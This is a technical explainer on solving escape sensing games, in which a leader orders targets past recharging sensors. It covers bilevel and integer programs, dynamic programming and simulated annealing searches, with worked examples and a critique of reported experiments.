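The follower's variables here must be whole numbers, so optimality conditions cannot replace the inner problem, as Boehmer and colleagues note. The game with targets worth 5, 4, 3 and 2 shows how much the leader can lose by planning against a relaxation of the follower's problem instead of the exact one.

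Under any ordering, a relaxed follower can capture 7 by sensing half of every target, since two halves never add up to more than 1. The table compares this with what a real follower can do.

| Order of values | Captured by the real follower | Captured by the relaxed follower | Kept by the leader against the real follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 4, 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4, 5, 3, 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
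| 5, 3, 2, 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

A single-level program built on the relaxation would rate the first three orderings equally and might return the third, which leaves the leader 2 worse off than the best ordering would. Tighter constraints would fix the relaxation in this small example. But the follower's problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no set of constraints that a computer can write down in polynomial time will make the relaxation exact for every game.

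When recharging times are short, this can be avoided with a method that Boehmer and colleagues do not use. Their dynamic program amounts to finding the most valuable path through a table of possible recent assignments. Finding that path is a linear program, and the leader's choice of which target goes in which position enters the program only through the rewards along the path. Duality therefore gives an exact single-level MILP. Its size depends on the table, which has about n(k + 1)^(τ+1) entries, or 448 for seven targets, three sensors and τ = 2, and about 133 million for 75 targets, ten sensors and τ = 5.

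### How a general bilevel solver proceeds

Boehmer and colleagues used MibS on their program. MibS is an open-source solver for bilevel programs with integer variables at both levels. *A Branch-and-Cut Algorithm for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (Tahernejad, Ralphs and DeNegre, 2020) describes how it works. MibS uses branch and bound, but it has to get its bounds differently from an ordinary integer programming solver.

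In a bilevel program, allowing fractions everywhere also changes the follower's reply, so the result may not be a bound. In the four-target game, a leader facing the relaxed follower can keep at most 7, but the true optimum is 9. MibS therefore also drops the requirement that the follower's reply be optimal. This always gives a valid bound because every ordering paired with a best response to it is still allowed.

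But the bound is very weak. Without the optimality requirement, the program can choose the follower plan that is best for the leader, which is to sense nothing. The initial bound for an escape sensing game is therefore the total value of all the targets, whatever the sensors can do. In the four-target game, it is 14.

MibS then tightens the bound by repeating these steps:

1. Solve the relaxation of the current case. If its bound is no better than the best leader strategy found so far, discard the case.
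2. If all the variables come out whole, solve the follower's integer program for the proposed leader strategy. If the proposed reply is as good for the follower as the true optimum, the pair is genuine and the case is closed.
3. Otherwise, combine the leader strategy with the follower's true best response. This gives a genuine solution, which may be the best so far.
4. Exclude the false pair by adding a *cut* (an inequality that no better genuine solution violates), or split the case in two.

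A good cut excludes much more than one pair. In the four-target game, suppose MibS tries the order 5, 4, 3, 2 and finds that the follower takes the two ends. The follower can use the same plan against any ordering with the 5 and the 2 at opposite ends, so the leader can't keep more than 7 with any of those four orderings. Several MibS cuts use a follower plan this way.

The solver also uses the fact that the follower's problem depends only on some of the leader's variables, which Tahernejad and colleagues call *linking variables*. Here they are the separation variables l. Once a case fixes all of them, the follower's optimal value is a constant and the remaining problem is an ordinary MILP. MibS stores the results to avoid solving the same follower problem twice.

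These exact solves take much of the computing time, and often most of it, so it matters when MibS performs them. Tahernejad and colleagues compared five rules for this timing on 125 test problems. Solving the follower's problem whenever the linking variables were whole numbers was slower than waiting until the current case had fixed them.

Tahernejad and Ralphs (2025), in *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems*, explain that the previous version of MibS applied its most useful cuts only when every variable had an integer value, which happened too rarely. The newer version, MibS 1.2, can also apply them to fractional solutions, and it performs substantially better. They also find that problems with exactly opposed objectives are easier than general ones, partly because special cuts apply. They trace the weakness of the relaxation mainly to the missing requirement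 that the follower's reply be optimal, and they consider how to generate stronger cuts efficiently an open question.

Boehmer and colleagues cite the 2020 description of MibS, so their results may not reflect these gains. Their program took about nine hours to solve with nine targets. They scored 3,000 random orderings of seven targets, using an exact follower response for each, in about five seconds. At that rate, scoring all 362,880 orderings of nine targets would take an estimated ten minutes, and scoring every ordering of 12 targets would take more than nine days.

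## How is the follower's best response solved exactly?

Once the leader has chosen an ordering, every target's position is a known number. The separation variables of the bilevel program become constants, which leaves the follower with an ordinary integer program. Number the targets by position, so that target i is the i-th to pass. As before, x_ij is 1 if sensor j senses target i, and column k + 1 stands for "no sensor". The program that Boehmer and colleagues give is

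minimise Σ_i v_i x_i,k+1
subject to Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every target i,
x_ij ≤ D_ij for every target i and sensor j, and
x_ij + x_i+1,j + … + x_i+τ,j ≤ 1 for every sensor j and every i from 1 to n − τ.

The first constraint gives each target to one sensor or to none. The second stops a sensor from taking targets it can't sense. The third covers a window of τ + 1 consecutive positions and allows each sensor at most one target in it. (If τ is n or more, a single window holds all the targets.)

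With 75 targets and ten sensors, there are 75 × 11 = 825 binary variables, and if τ is 5, there are 75 + 750 + 700 = 1,525 constraints. In the main test setting, a sensor can sense a given target with probability 0.2, so on average 600 of the 750 sensor variables must be 0, and a solver can drop them before it starts.

The bilevel program had to state the recharging rule pair by pair because the neighbouring targets were not known in advance. Pairwise constraints would also work here, but there would be 3,600 of them instead of 700 window constraints, and the relaxation would be weaker. In the previous section's game with one sensor, pairwise constraints let the relaxed follower sense half of every target. The window constraints rule this out, and for all four orderings in the table, the relaxed follower captures exactly what the real one does.

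### Four targets by hand

Take targets a, b, c and d, worth 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a recharging time of 1, so that no sensor can take two neighbours. Sensor 1 can sense a, b and c, and sensor 2 can sense a and d. The leader sends the targets in the order a, b, c, d. Writing u for "unsensed" and leaving out the impossible assignments, the follower's program is

minimise 5x_au + 4x_bu + 3x_cu + 2x_du
subject to x_a1 + x_a2 + x_au = 1, x_b1 + x_bu = 1, x_c1 + x_cu = 1, x_d2 + x_du = 1,
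x_a1 + x_b1 ≤ 1 and x_b1 + x_c1 ≤ 1.

Sensor 2 needs no window constraint, because a and d are three positions apart.

The best choice for sensor 1 alone is a and c, which are worth 8 together. Sensor 2 would then cover d, but b would get through, leaving the leader 4. The follower does better by using sensor 2 for a and d and sensor 1 for b. That plan senses a, b and d and leaves the leader 3.

No plan leaves less than 3. Only sensor 1 can sense b and c, and it cannot sense both because they are neighbours. At least one of them therefore gets through, and the less valuable one is worth 3. In the program, x_b1 + x_c1 ≤ 1 implies x_bu + x_cu ≥ 1. This holds for fractional values too, so the relaxation also has the value 3 and the solver does not have to branch.

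The leader can improve on this ordering by moving d to the front. In the order d, a, b, c, sensor 2 can sense only one of d and a, and the follower's best response is to sense a, c and d, which leaves 4. No order gives the leader more than 4. If b and c are not adjacent, sensor 1 can sense both and sensor 2 can sense a, leaving at most 2. If b and c are adjacent, a can be next to only one of them, so sensor 1 can sense a and the other one while sensor 2 senses d, leaving at most 4.

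### What the solver proves

Boehmer and colleagues solve the program with Gurobi, a commercial solver based on branch and bound. *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a book on heuristics for integer programs, describes three phases of such a run: finding a feasible solution, improving it, and proving that the best one is optimal. The first is trivial here because sensing nothing is always a valid plan. The third ends when the value left by the best plan found equals the lower bound from the relaxations.

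In practice, the solver can stop before the two bounds are equal. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that it stops when the relative gap between them falls below a set limit, which is 0.0001, or 0.01%, in a sample log. If all the targets have whole-number values and the total value the follower leaves is less than 10,000, the plan found is optimal, because the gap is less than 1 and any better plan would differ by at least 1.

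The test games use random fractional values between 0 and 1, so the tolerance could matter slightly there. In the games with 10,000 targets and ten sensors, the follower leaves about 1,321 on average. If Boehmer and colleagues kept the limit at 0.01%, which they do not state, the solver could stop up to 0.13 short of the optimum. For their games with 75 targets, the same estimate gives less than 0.002.

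### The dynamic program

Boehmer and colleagues' dynamic program solves the follower's problem without an integer program. It needs to store only the most recent assignments because they determine which sensors are ready. Two partial plans with the same recent assignments have the same options from then on, so the program can discard the worse one.

Let J[i, b_1, …, b_τ+1] be the smallest value that can have got through among the first i targets, if b_1 took target i, b_2 took target i − 1, and so on. Each b is a sensor or "none". Then

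J[i, b_1, …, b_τ+1] = min over s of J[i − 1, b_2, …, b_τ+1, s], plus v_i if b_1 is "none".

The entry is infinite if b_1 is a sensor that cannot sense target i, or one that appears again among b_2, …, b_τ+1 and is therefore still recharging.

In the four-target game, τ is 1, so it is enough to remember what happened to the latest target. The smallest values let through for the order a, b, c, d are as follows.

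| After target | Latest target unsensed | Sensor 1 took it | Sensor 2 took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 0 | impossible |
| c | 3 | 4 | impossible |
| d | 5 | impossible | 3 |

The 0 in the second row comes from the plan in which sensor 2 takes a, leaving sensor 1 free for b. In the third row, sensor 1 can take c only if it did not take b, so the 4 is the value of b. The smallest number in the last row is 3, and tracing it back gives the plan found above.

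The table has about n(k + 1)^(τ+1) entries, and filling each one requires comparing up to k + 1 earlier entries, so the running time is O(n(k + 1)^(τ+2)). For 75 targets, ten sensors and τ = 5, this comes to 75 × 11^7, or about 1.5 billion steps for a single best response.

This figure overstates the work that a careful implementation would need. Remembering the last τ assignments is enough, and no sensor can appear twice among them, which leaves 63,591 combinations per position instead of 1.77 million. The sensing matrix reduces the number further. In the main test setting, an average of two sensors can take each target, so with "none" a target has three options. Six consecutive targets then have at most 3^6 = 729 assignments on average, which comes to about 55,000 steps for the whole ordering. These are estimates from the test settings. Boehmer and colleagues give no timings for the dynamic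 program, so it is unknown whether it would be faster than the integer program at this size. It would be slower on larger games. With 20 sensors and τ = 10, the same estimate gives up to 49 million assignments per position.

The dynamic program runs much faster when sensors share a *type*, meaning that they can sense the same targets. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the follower can treat the ℓ sensors of one type as a single large sensor that takes at most ℓ targets in any τ + 1 consecutive positions. If more than ℓ targets fell in such a window, one sensor would have to take two that are too close together. Otherwise, the follower can assign the targets in order, each to the sensor of that type that has been idle longest, which will always be ready. The running time then depends on the number of types instead of the number of sensors. For ten sensors of two types, this reduces the number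 of steps from 1.5 billion to about 164,000.

A pirate fleet with two kinds of boat would fit this description, but the random test games do not, because two sensors almost never have identical lists of 75 targets.

### Why the integer program might be so fast

The integer program solves games with 10,000 targets in about a minute, even though the follower's problem is NP-complete. Boehmer and colleagues do not test why it is this fast, but the structure of the window constraints may partly explain it.

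Boehmer and colleagues point out that the follower faces a scheduling problem. The sensors are machines and the targets are jobs. A job is lost unless a machine starts it the moment it arrives, and each job keeps its machine busy for τ + 1 positions. Problems with fixed job times are called *interval scheduling*, and Kolen, Lenstra and colleagues survey them in *Interval Scheduling* (2006). If the machines are identical, choosing the most valuable set of jobs is a minimum-cost flow problem, solvable in polynomial time.

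For identical sensors, the flow has one unit per sensor, and each unit moves along the line of positions. From position i, it can step to i + 1 and collect nothing, or jump to i + τ + 1 and collect v_i. Only one unit can use each jump because a target can be sensed only once. Flow problems with whole-number capacities always have a whole-number optimum.

The same result follows from the constraints. Suppose there are ℓ sensors of one type, and let X_i be 1 if any of them senses target i and 0 otherwise. For the follower's problem, it is enough to require that the X_i in any window sum to at most ℓ. In the matrix of these constraints, the ones in each row are consecutive and all other entries are 0. Brank and Hočevar (2026), in *Concavity of cardinality-constrained interval stabbing and interval cover problems*, use the fact that such a matrix is *totally unimodular*, meaning that every square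 submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1.

This property rules out fractions. If a linear program has an optimum, it has one at a corner of the feasible region. Each corner is the solution of a square system of constraints that hold with equality, and solving that system means dividing by its determinant. The determinant here is 1 or −1, so the solution consists of whole numbers if the right-hand sides do. The relaxation therefore gives the follower's exact best response without branching. In the version with separate variables for each sensor, the relaxation may split a target between two identical sensors, but the bound is still exact.

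(Brank and Hočevar use the same property to prove diminishing returns in a problem about choosing points that hit as many valuable intervals as possible. Their argument carries over to identical sensors: each extra one captures at most as much additional value as the one before.)

The argument no longer holds when there are several types of sensor. Each type's windows still have consecutive ones, but the rule that only one sensor can take a target now links the types. In the flow formulation, each type is a separate commodity competing for the same jumps, and flows with several commodities can have fractional optima.

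In a small game, five targets, each worth 2, pass two sensors with τ = 2. Sensor 1 can sense the first, third and fifth targets, and sensor 2 can sense all but the third. The follower can sense at most three targets, worth 6. In the relaxed problem, which allows fractional assignments, the follower can set all seven possible assignments to one half without breaking any constraint and capture 7. The solver must then branch, for example on whether sensor 1 takes the third target. If it does, sensor 2 can add at most two more. If it does not, the constraints still allow only three targets in total. Both cases give 6, and the search ends.

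The loss of structure is serious in the worst case, because weighted interval scheduling becomes NP-hard once each job has its own arbitrary list of suitable machines, as Kolen and colleagues note. Hermelin, Itzhaki and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Interval Scheduling on Unrelated Machines*, cite a 1987 algorithm by Arkin and Silverberg that solves this version in O(kn^(k+1)) time for k machines. The follower's problem is a special case, so fixing the number of sensors makes it solvable in polynomial time, just as fixing the recharging time does. This is little help in practice, since 75 targets and ten sensors would take about 4 × 10^21 steps. Hermelin and colleagues also give strong evidence that the exponent of n must grow with the number of machines in the general scheduling problem. But their proof uses jobs of different lengths, so it does not directly apply to sensors that all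 recharge equally fast.

Sensors often overlap in the test games. In the main setting, which has ten sensors, about 62% of targets can be sensed by two or more of them, as estimated from the 0.2 probability that a given sensor can sense a given target. This argument alone probably doesn't guarantee integer solutions for most relaxations in that setting, but it makes near-integer solutions plausible.

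*Scheduling with Mandatory Breaks* (Ghildiyal and Muralidhara, 2026) provides a precedent for that. It studies interval scheduling in which every machine must have an uninterrupted break, and the aim is to use as few machines as possible. For any fixed break length of 2 or more, deciding whether a given number of machines is enough is NP-complete. But the relaxation's variables enter the constraints only through sums of consecutive variables, so Ghildiyal and Muralidhara can round a fractional solution to a real schedule that needs at most one machine more than the optimum.

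For escape sensing games, counting how often the solver branches would test this directly. Gurobi's log already includes the number of cases explored, so the test would take very little extra work. In denser games with ten sensors, the published running times vary widely between games of the same size, which may mean that a few games need much more branching than the rest.

### Followers that need no integer program

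In the classical security games described earlier, finding the follower's best response requires only a short expected-payoff calculation for each target, plus a sorting step if the follower attacks several targets at once. An integer program would give the same answer more slowly.

Boehmer and colleagues also study a version of the escape sensing game without coordination between sensors. The sensors stand in a fixed order along the channel, and whenever one is ready, it takes the first target it can sense. Simulation then determines which targets get through. With the order a, b, c, d and sensor 1 in front, sensor 1 takes a, misses b while it recharges, and takes c. Sensor 2 takes d. The leader keeps 4, compared with 3 against a coordinated follower.

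Because the sensors now follow a fixed rule instead of optimising, the leader's problem fits into one integer program. To encode the rule, the program needs a variable for every pair of targets and every sensor, recording whether the sensor is still recharging from one target when the other passes. For 75 targets and ten sensors, that means 56,250 such variables, compared with 825 in the coordinated follower's program. The leader's problem also remains NP-hard, even if every target is worth the same and each sensor can be used only once.

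## How does a search over leader strategies use the exact solver, and where should the time go?

With 75 targets and ten sensors, computing one exact follower response takes roughly a tenth of a second. The leader has about 2.5 × 10^109 possible orderings, so the outer search can score only a tiny sample of them and needs a way to choose which ones to send to the solver. Boehmer and colleagues compare two ways of choosing, SA_Relax and SA, both forms of simulated annealing.

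### Simulated annealing

The simplest method, *local search*, starts from some ordering and repeatedly makes a small change, keeping it if it helps. It gets stuck at the first *local optimum*, an ordering that no single change improves, though much better orderings may exist. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, proposed escaping local optima by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. They took the acceptance rule from a method physicists use to simulate particles at a fixed temperature, and the name from annealing, the slow cooling that lets a solid settle into a regular structure.

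If a change lowers the score by Δ, the search accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the *temperature* T has the same units as the score. A loss of 1 is accepted 90% of the time at T = 10, 37% at T = 1 and less than 0.01% at T = 0.1. The search therefore moves almost at random while T is high and becomes local search as T falls.

Mathematicians have proved that annealing almost surely ends at an optimal solution if it cools slowly enough. But Johnson, Aragon and colleagues point out in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1989, with the same title as the original article) that cooling this slowly may take longer than trying every solution. In practice annealing is a heuristic, and its results depend on the settings.

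### SA_Relax: one random swap, one exact solve

SA_Relax runs as follows:

1. Pick a random ordering, set T to 100, and solve the follower's integer program to get the leader's payoff.
2. Swap two randomly chosen targets.
3. Solve the follower's integer program for the new ordering.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Move to the new ordering if e^((new payoff − old payoff)/T) is larger than that number. An improvement makes the exponential greater than 1, so the search always accepts it.
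5. Multiply T by 0.9. If T is still above 0.00001, return to step 2. Otherwise, output the current ordering.

Boehmer and colleagues run all this three times from different random orderings and keep the best of the three results. (The "Relax" in the name refers to the less thorough search. The integer program keeps all its constraints.)

The previous section's game, with targets a, b, c and d worth 5, 4, 3 and 2, is small enough to show one step of the search. The order a, b, c, d gives the leader a payoff of 3. Of the six possible swaps, one gives the order c, b, a, d, which has the optimal payoff of 4. Three leave the payoff at 3, and two reduce it to 0. SA_Relax accepts a drop from 3 to 0 with probability 97% at T = 100, 5% at T = 1, and practically zero at T = 0.1.

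The cooling rule multiplies T by 0.9 at each step, and T has to fall by a factor of ten million, so each run has 153 steps. Each run needs one exact solve per step and one for its starting ordering, so three runs need 462 exact solves, whatever the number of targets.

The reported times fit this count. With seven targets, SA_Relax took 0.81 seconds, or 1.75 milliseconds per solve, almost the same as the 1.71 milliseconds per ordering in the random sample of 3,000. With 75 targets and ten sensors, it took 49.6 seconds, or about 0.107 seconds per solve.

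### SA: score every swap roughly, then solve the best tenth

An ordering of n targets has n(n − 1)/2 *neighbours*, the orderings that are one swap away. For 75 targets that is 2,775. SA_Relax tries one of them per step, while SA looks at them all:

1. For every neighbour, build a follower plan with a fast greedy heuristic and record how much value it leaves the leader.
2. Take the tenth of the neighbours with the highest recorded values and solve the follower's integer program for each.
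3. Choose the neighbour with the highest exact payoff, then apply the same acceptance and cooling rules as SA_Relax.

The greedy heuristic goes through the targets from most to least valuable. It assigns each one to a sensor that can sense it and has no other target within τ positions. If several sensors qualify, it picks one at random. If none does, the target goes undetected.

In the four-target game, either sensor can take target a. Suppose the random choice always gives it to sensor 1. The six neighbours of the order a, b, c, d then score as follows (derived by hand).

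| Neighbour | Greedy estimate of the leader's payoff | Exact payoff |
|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d | 7 | 0 |
| c, b, a, d | 4 | 4 |
| a, b, d, c | 4 | 0 |
| d, b, c, a | 3 | 3 |
| a, c, b, d | 3 | 3 |
| a, d, c, b | 3 | 3 |

The heuristic ranks b, a, c, d first, although the follower can sense every target in that order. A search that relied only on the estimates would move to that ordering. SA uses them only to choose which neighbours to solve exactly, so a bad estimate can waste a solve but can't by itself give a poor ordering a high exact value. It can still keep a good ordering out of the top tenth.

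Each step needs 2,775 greedy plans and about a tenth as many exact solves, or 277. Three runs of 153 steps therefore need about 1.27 million greedy plans and 127,000 exact solves.

| 75 targets, ten sensors | SA_Relax | SA |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy plans per step | 0 | 2,775 |
| Exact solves per step | 1 | about 277 |
| Exact solves in three runs (derived) | 462 | about 127,000 |
| Reported time, default setting | 49.6 seconds | 28,101 seconds (7.8 hours) |

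At a high temperature such as T = 100, both SA and SA_Relax accept nearly every candidate. SA_Relax therefore performs a random walk, but SA still climbs from the first step because its candidate is the best of about 277 solved neighbours.

The drawback is that SA can alternate between a local optimum and one of its neighbours. While T is high, SA leaves the optimum for the best neighbour it has solved, even if that neighbour is worse. The optimum is itself a neighbour of the new ordering and may well be the best candidate at the next step, which would take SA back to it. The random choices in the greedy heuristic make this less likely because they change which neighbours are solved exactly.

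### Where SA's seconds go

SA's running time is roughly

runs × steps × (neighbours × time per greedy plan + solved neighbours × time per exact solve).

Boehmer and colleagues report only SA's total time. If an exact solve takes 0.107 seconds, as in SA_Relax, the 127,000 solves would account for about 13,700 of the 28,101 seconds, and greedy planning would take the other half, at about 11 milliseconds per plan. For seven targets, the same calculation attributes between half and two thirds of SA's time to greedy planning. These are only estimates, because the orderings that SA visits may be harder for the solver than those SA_Relax visits.

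On these figures, solving every neighbour exactly would take about 38 hours, so the screen makes SA about five times as fast. The speedup is less than tenfold, even though only a tenth of the neighbours are solved exactly, because the greedy plans take time too. For the same reason, reducing that fraction to a hundredth would save only about 44% of the running time. A faster implementation of the greedy heuristic could save about as much without removing any exact solves.

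Boehmer and colleagues chose the fraction, μ, by testing different values on 50 random games with ten targets, five sensors and τ = 2, in which each sensor could sense each target with probability 0.5. They judged 0.1 a good trade-off between the leader's payoff and running time, and used it throughout. An ordering of ten targets has 45 neighbours, so a tenth of them is four or five. With 75 targets, a tenth is 277. The search may need a fixed number of exact solves per step rather than a fixed fraction, but the tuning games were all one size, so they can't be used to test this.

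The tuning also covered three versions of the greedy heuristic, which differ in how they choose among the available sensors. One chooses at random, another chooses the sensor whose remaining targets have the lowest total value, and the third chooses the sensor that would lose the least value by recharging, counting only targets within τ positions. The main experiments use the random version.

SA also suits parallel computing better than SA_Relax. The 277 exact solves in one SA step are independent, so many processors could share them. SA_Relax has to finish each step before it starts the next, although its three runs could proceed in parallel.

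### Seven targets: an easy test

Boehmer and colleagues first tested the methods on 50 games with seven targets, three sensors and τ = 2, where the bilevel solver MibS can find the optimum. In the default setting, with a sensing probability of 0.2, the optimum averaged 2.29 and MibS took 116 seconds to find it. SA reached the same average in 4.78 seconds and SA_Relax in 0.81 seconds.

They repeated the test in two other settings. In the *Euclidean* setting, targets and sensors are random points in a unit square, and a sensor can sense a target less than 0.3 away. In the *random-level* setting, each target has a difficulty and each sensor a skill, both between 0 and 1, and the chance that the sensor can sense the target is (1 − difficulty) × skill. SA_Relax again matched the optimum in both. SA fell short only in the Euclidean setting, by 0.001 on average.

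These results confirm that the methods work, but they are little evidence of how the methods would perform on larger games. Picking one ordering at random gives the leader 2.16 in the default setting, or 94% of the optimum. The best of 3,000 random orderings matched the optimum in all three settings. This is not surprising, because seven targets have only 5,040 orderings, and an ordering and its reverse always have the same value. That leaves at most 2,520 different cases, and 3,000 random draws should cover about 70% of them.

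### Seventy-five targets: a large gap

The optimum is unknown for games with 75 targets, ten sensors and τ = 5. Boehmer and colleagues compared the methods on nine games per setting, and the table gives the leader's average payoff.

| Method | Default | Euclidean | Random-level | Seconds (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 15.96 | 18.4 | 17.3 | 28,101 |
| SA_Relax | 8.76 | 10.53 | 12.3 | 49.6 |
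| Best of many random orderings | 8.27 | 9.54 | 11.68 | 25,036 |
| One random ordering | 6.19 | 6.86 | 9.68 | 0.001 |

SA's advantage is too large to be due to chance in a sample of nine games. In the default setting, the standard deviation of payoffs across games was only about 1, and SA's lead over SA_Relax is 7.2.

Raw payoffs understate the difference because part of each payoff does not depend on the ordering. In the default setting, the chance that none of the ten sensors can sense a given target is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so around eight of the 75 targets are safe in any order. Together they are worth about 4. Subtracting 4 leaves roughly 12 for SA, 4.8 for SA_Relax and 2.2 for a random ordering. By this estimate, SA gains about two and a half times as much as SA_Relax from targets that the follower could have sensed.

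When each sensor can sense each target with probability 0.5, almost no target is automatically safe. The leader's average payoff in those games was 2.26 with SA, 0.56 with SA_Relax and 0.15 with a random ordering. SA again took more than seven hours and SA_Relax less than a minute.

### Uncoordinated sensors: the same search without integer programs

Against uncoordinated sensors, simulation gives the leader's exact payoff, so SA can score all 2,775 neighbours without greedy estimates or integer programs. In the default setting with 75 targets, SA took 485 seconds, compared with 28,101 against coordinated sensors. The search goes through the same number of steps and neighbours in both cases, so about 98% of the longer time is due to the follower's planning.

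| Method, uncoordinated sensors, default setting | 10 targets, 5 sensors | Seconds | 75 targets, 10 sensors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 3.10 | 0.15 | unknown | – |
| SA | 2.83 | 0.70 | 16.57 | 485 |
| SA_Relax | 3.06 | 0.02 | 12.3 | 3.14 |
| Best of many random orderings | 2.91 | 0.81 | 12.75 | 458 |
| One random ordering | 1.90 | 0.001 | 9.2 | 0.001 |

SA wins clearly with 75 targets here too, so its advantage at that size does not depend on the greedy screen.

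With ten targets, however, SA did worse than SA_Relax in all three settings, even though it took 35 times as long in the default one. It also did worse than the best of 1,000 random orderings. This is probably because SA always moves to the best neighbour, so a run can end up going back and forth around the first local optimum it reaches. The random greedy estimates in SA_Relax vary its moves, so it explores a wider range of orderings in a small game. The quality of the final ordering therefore depends on which orderings the search evaluates, as well as on how much computing time it uses.

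Comparing the two versions of the game provides a further check on SA. For any ordering, coordinated sensors can copy what uncoordinated ones would do, so the leader's best payoff against uncoordinated sensors must be at least as high as against coordinated ones. In the Euclidean setting, however, SA found orderings worth 18.4 on average against coordinated sensors and 17.2 against uncoordinated ones. If both averages come from the same games, SA fell short of the best payoff against uncoordinated sensors by at least 1.2 on average, but if the games were different, chance could explain the difference.

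### Is SA better, or did it just have more time?

In the default setting with 75 targets, SA used 567 times as much computing time as SA_Relax and about 276 times as many exact solves. Boehmer and colleagues conclude that SA clearly outperforms SA_Relax on large games, which is true of the programs as they ran them. But they never gave SA_Relax the same amount of time, so the experiment can't show how much of SA's advantage comes from its method and how much from the extra computing time.

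In one comparison on *graph partitioning*, giving two methods equal running time removed almost all of the difference between their results. The task is to split the points of a network into two equal halves with as few links between them as possible. Johnson and colleagues compared annealing with the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, a specialised method about 100 times as fast. On a network of 500 points, a single annealing run cut an average of 213.3 links, and a single Kernighan–Lin run cut an average of 232.3. The best of 100 Kernighan–Lin runs, which together took about as long as one annealing run, averaged 214.3.

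For SA_Relax, the extra time could go into more restarts or longer runs. More restarts would probably not be enough to match SA's 15.96. In the default setting, the best of a very large number of random orderings was only about 2 better than the average one. If short SA_Relax runs vary about as much as random orderings, the best of 1,700 would reach only about 10. This estimate is rough because Boehmer and colleagues do not report how much the runs vary.

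Longer runs are more promising, because the existing ones are very short. One run of SA_Relax tries 153 swaps, or about 6% of the neighbours of a single ordering. Johnson and colleagues warn that annealing tends to give poor results when the number of trials at each temperature is well below the number of neighbours. Their standard setting was 16 trials per neighbour at every temperature, and a typical run on the 500-point network made about 400,000 trials for 500 neighbours. Relative to the number of neighbours, that is more than 14,000 times as long as a run of SA_Relax.

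Much of this short run is also spent at temperatures where the payoffs hardly matter. Swapping two targets can't lower the leader's payoff by more than their combined value, because the follower could already have sensed all the other targets it senses after the swap. Target values in the test games are at most 1, so no swap costs the leader more than 2. From the cooling rule it follows that:

- for the first 34 steps, SA_Relax accepts even a loss of 2 at least half the time;
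- for the first 56 steps, it accepts a loss of 0.2 at least half the time;
- for the last 66 steps, it accepts a loss of 0.05 less than 1% of the time.

More than a third of the run is therefore close to a random walk, and more than two fifths is close to plain local search. Only about 30 steps fall in between, where annealing is supposed to help.

Johnson and colleagues tested the hot phase and found that it did not improve the results. In a long run that began by accepting about 90% of changes, the early solutions were barely distinguishable from random ones. Starting at a temperature where the search accepted about 40% of changes, and stopping slightly earlier, gave equally good results in less than half the time. For SA_Relax, starting near T = 0.3 instead of 100 would free 56 of the 153 steps for slower cooling at useful temperatures.

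With SA's full budget, SA_Relax could make about 87,000 trials in each of three runs, or about 31 per neighbour. It is not known whether that would match SA. Long annealing runs can beat many short searches. On the 500-point network, the worst of 1,000 annealing runs cut 225 links, while the best of 3.6 million local searches cut 232. Each set of runs took about 600 hours in total. But the advantage depends on the problem. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (the second part of the study), Johnson, Schevon and colleagues found that annealing could not beat repeated local search, after accounting for running time, on number partitioning, the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with sums as close as possible.

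Boehmer and colleagues included one comparison that ran for nearly the same time as SA, which kept the best of many random orderings. In the default setting, it took 25,036 seconds and reached 8.27, less than SA_Relax reached in under a minute. Running time alone clearly does not explain SA's result, because a search that ignores what it has already found wastes nearly all of its time.

However, the reported size of this random sample is hard to believe. Boehmer and colleagues give it as 3 × 10^7 orderings in both the conference paper and the full version. Finishing that many in seven hours would require scoring each one in 0.8 milliseconds, about 130 times as fast as the exact solves in SA_Relax, which took 0.107 seconds each. The exponent may be a misprint, since a sample of 3 × 10^5 would mean 0.083 seconds per ordering, which is close to the SA_Relax time. They may also have used many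 processors or a faster way of scoring. If the true number is 3 × 10^5, random sampling still used more than twice as many exact solves as SA.

The times for uncoordinated sensors are also not quite consistent. With 75 targets, SA's 485 seconds work out to 0.4 milliseconds per simulation, but SA_Relax's 3.14 seconds work out to 7 milliseconds per simulation. SA_Relax may have run for more steps in that test than the published schedule implies, or its time may include fixed overhead.

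Three more runs would settle most of this: SA_Relax with 567 times as many steps, SA_Relax with the same number of steps but a cooler start, and SA with a random tenth of the neighbours in place of the greedy selection. The uncoordinated game would be the quickest to test first, since matching SA's running time there would take SA_Relax about eight minutes per game. A poor result would still leave some doubt because, as Johnson and colleagues observe, experiments can show that annealing works well but can't prove that it works badly, since someone can always blame the settings.

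### The same decisions with fewer exact solves

The search only has to decide whether to accept each ordering it considers, so it doesn't need every ordering's exact payoff. A follower plan that takes little compute to find is sometimes enough to make that decision with certainty. The shortcuts below follow from the structure of the game, and Boehmer and colleagues do not use them.

Any valid follower plan, however poor, gives an upper limit on the leader's payoff, because the follower's best response leaves the leader no more than that plan does. SA_Relax could therefore draw its random number r before solving anything. It will accept the new ordering only if

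new payoff > old payoff + T × ln r.

The right-hand side is then a known threshold. If a greedy plan leaves the leader no more than the threshold, SA_Relax can reject the ordering without calling the solver, and the solver would have led to the same decision. Suppose the current order is c, b, a, d, worth 4, with T = 0.01 and r = 0.5. The threshold is 3.993. For the neighbour a, b, c, d, the greedy heuristic finds a plan that leaves either 3 or 4, depending on its random choice. If it leaves 3, the search can reject the neighbour. If it leaves 4, the search must call the solver, which can stop as soon as it finds any plan that leaves 3.993 or less. Only an accepted ordering needs a complete solve, because later steps will use its payoff. This should save the most time late in the run, when the search rejects almost every neighbour.

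SA could use the same upper limits to find the best of all the neighbours instead of the best of a tenth of them. It would solve the neighbours from the highest greedy estimate down, and stop when the best exact payoff so far is at least as high as the next estimate. In the table of six neighbours, SA would first solve b, a, c, d and get 0, then solve c, b, a, d and get 4. No remaining estimate is above 4, so no other neighbour can be better, and SA would stop after two solves. With 75 targets, the number of solves would depend on how close the greedy estimates are to the exact payoffs. If most estimates are far too high, this could take more solves than the fixed tenth.

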